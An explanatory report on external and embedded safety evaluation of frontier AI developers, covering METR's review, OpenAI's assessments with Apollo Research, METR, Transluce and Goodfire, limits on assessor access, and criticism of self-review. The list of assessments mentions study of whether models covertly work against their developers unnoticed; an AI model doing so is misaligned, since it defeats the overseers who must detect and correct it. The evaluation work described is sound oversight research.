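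Some AI developers have allowed outside review of their internal AI use. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, developers gave METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, access to their most capable internal models and information about how they used and monitored AI. METR reviewed each company as a whole instead of a single product, so it could cover models that nobody planned to release. It wrote a private report for each company and then a public report. The companies approved which non-public information METR could disclose.

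Embedded evaluators would go further by working inside the company. Anthropic pledged in September to admit independent evaluators with the access of an employee, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and named four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their work:

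- Apollo Research will examine whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers.

Of the assessments, Apollo Research's deals most directly with internal deployment. Six Apollo staff will work within OpenAI for four months (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Transluce has only six weeks for its assessment (*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*).

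OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may talk to, though Apollo can suggest names. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* says OpenAI may withhold information for security, intellectual property or technical reasons, but has agreed not to do so merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, so readers will at least know where evidence is missing.

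These terms give assessors far less access than employees have. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Talking to staff could reveal problems that an assessor with a fixed list of documents wouldn't know to ask about. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the programme doesn't meet Altman's pledge. OpenAI replies that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

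### Criticism of self-review

Warnings from developers' own staff are strong evidence against leaving developers to review themselves. *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a New York Times investigation carried by The Straits Times, reports that two employees emailed executives with this warning months before the Hugging Face attack. Executives, who had the power to act on the warning but also had a release date to meet, told them that tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time.

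OpenAI later dismissed three employees who worked on safety. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been its technical contact for two outside evaluators who investigated the attack. He said afterwards that the company was quietly retreating from its promise of employee-like access. His statement doesn't establish why OpenAI dismissed him, and he may have grievances as a former employee, but he knew how the investigation had worked.

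OpenAI has responded to the lawsuit by saying that every major AI developer has found the same problem, and that OpenAI has published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. The pauses also support the developers' case, since they cost money and delayed research. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said the company had paused 25% of its production engineering projects to work on security, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*. Outsiders learned much of what they know about these failures from the companies' own posts, and a company that expected a lawsuit after each disclosure might publish less.

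But a willingness to pause after an attack doesn't address the complaint that OpenAI ignored a warning before it. An outside assessor would address that complaint more directly than another internal committee, if the assessor had the right to hear from any employee and to publish a warning that executives had rejected.

Altman and Anthropic both accept that companies can't settle everything alone. Altman wants shared safety standards, because competing companies know too little about one another's practices. Anthropic wants a lawful and verifiable way for the whole industry to control its pace. A company that pauses alone bears all the disadvantages, while its competitors can keep training.
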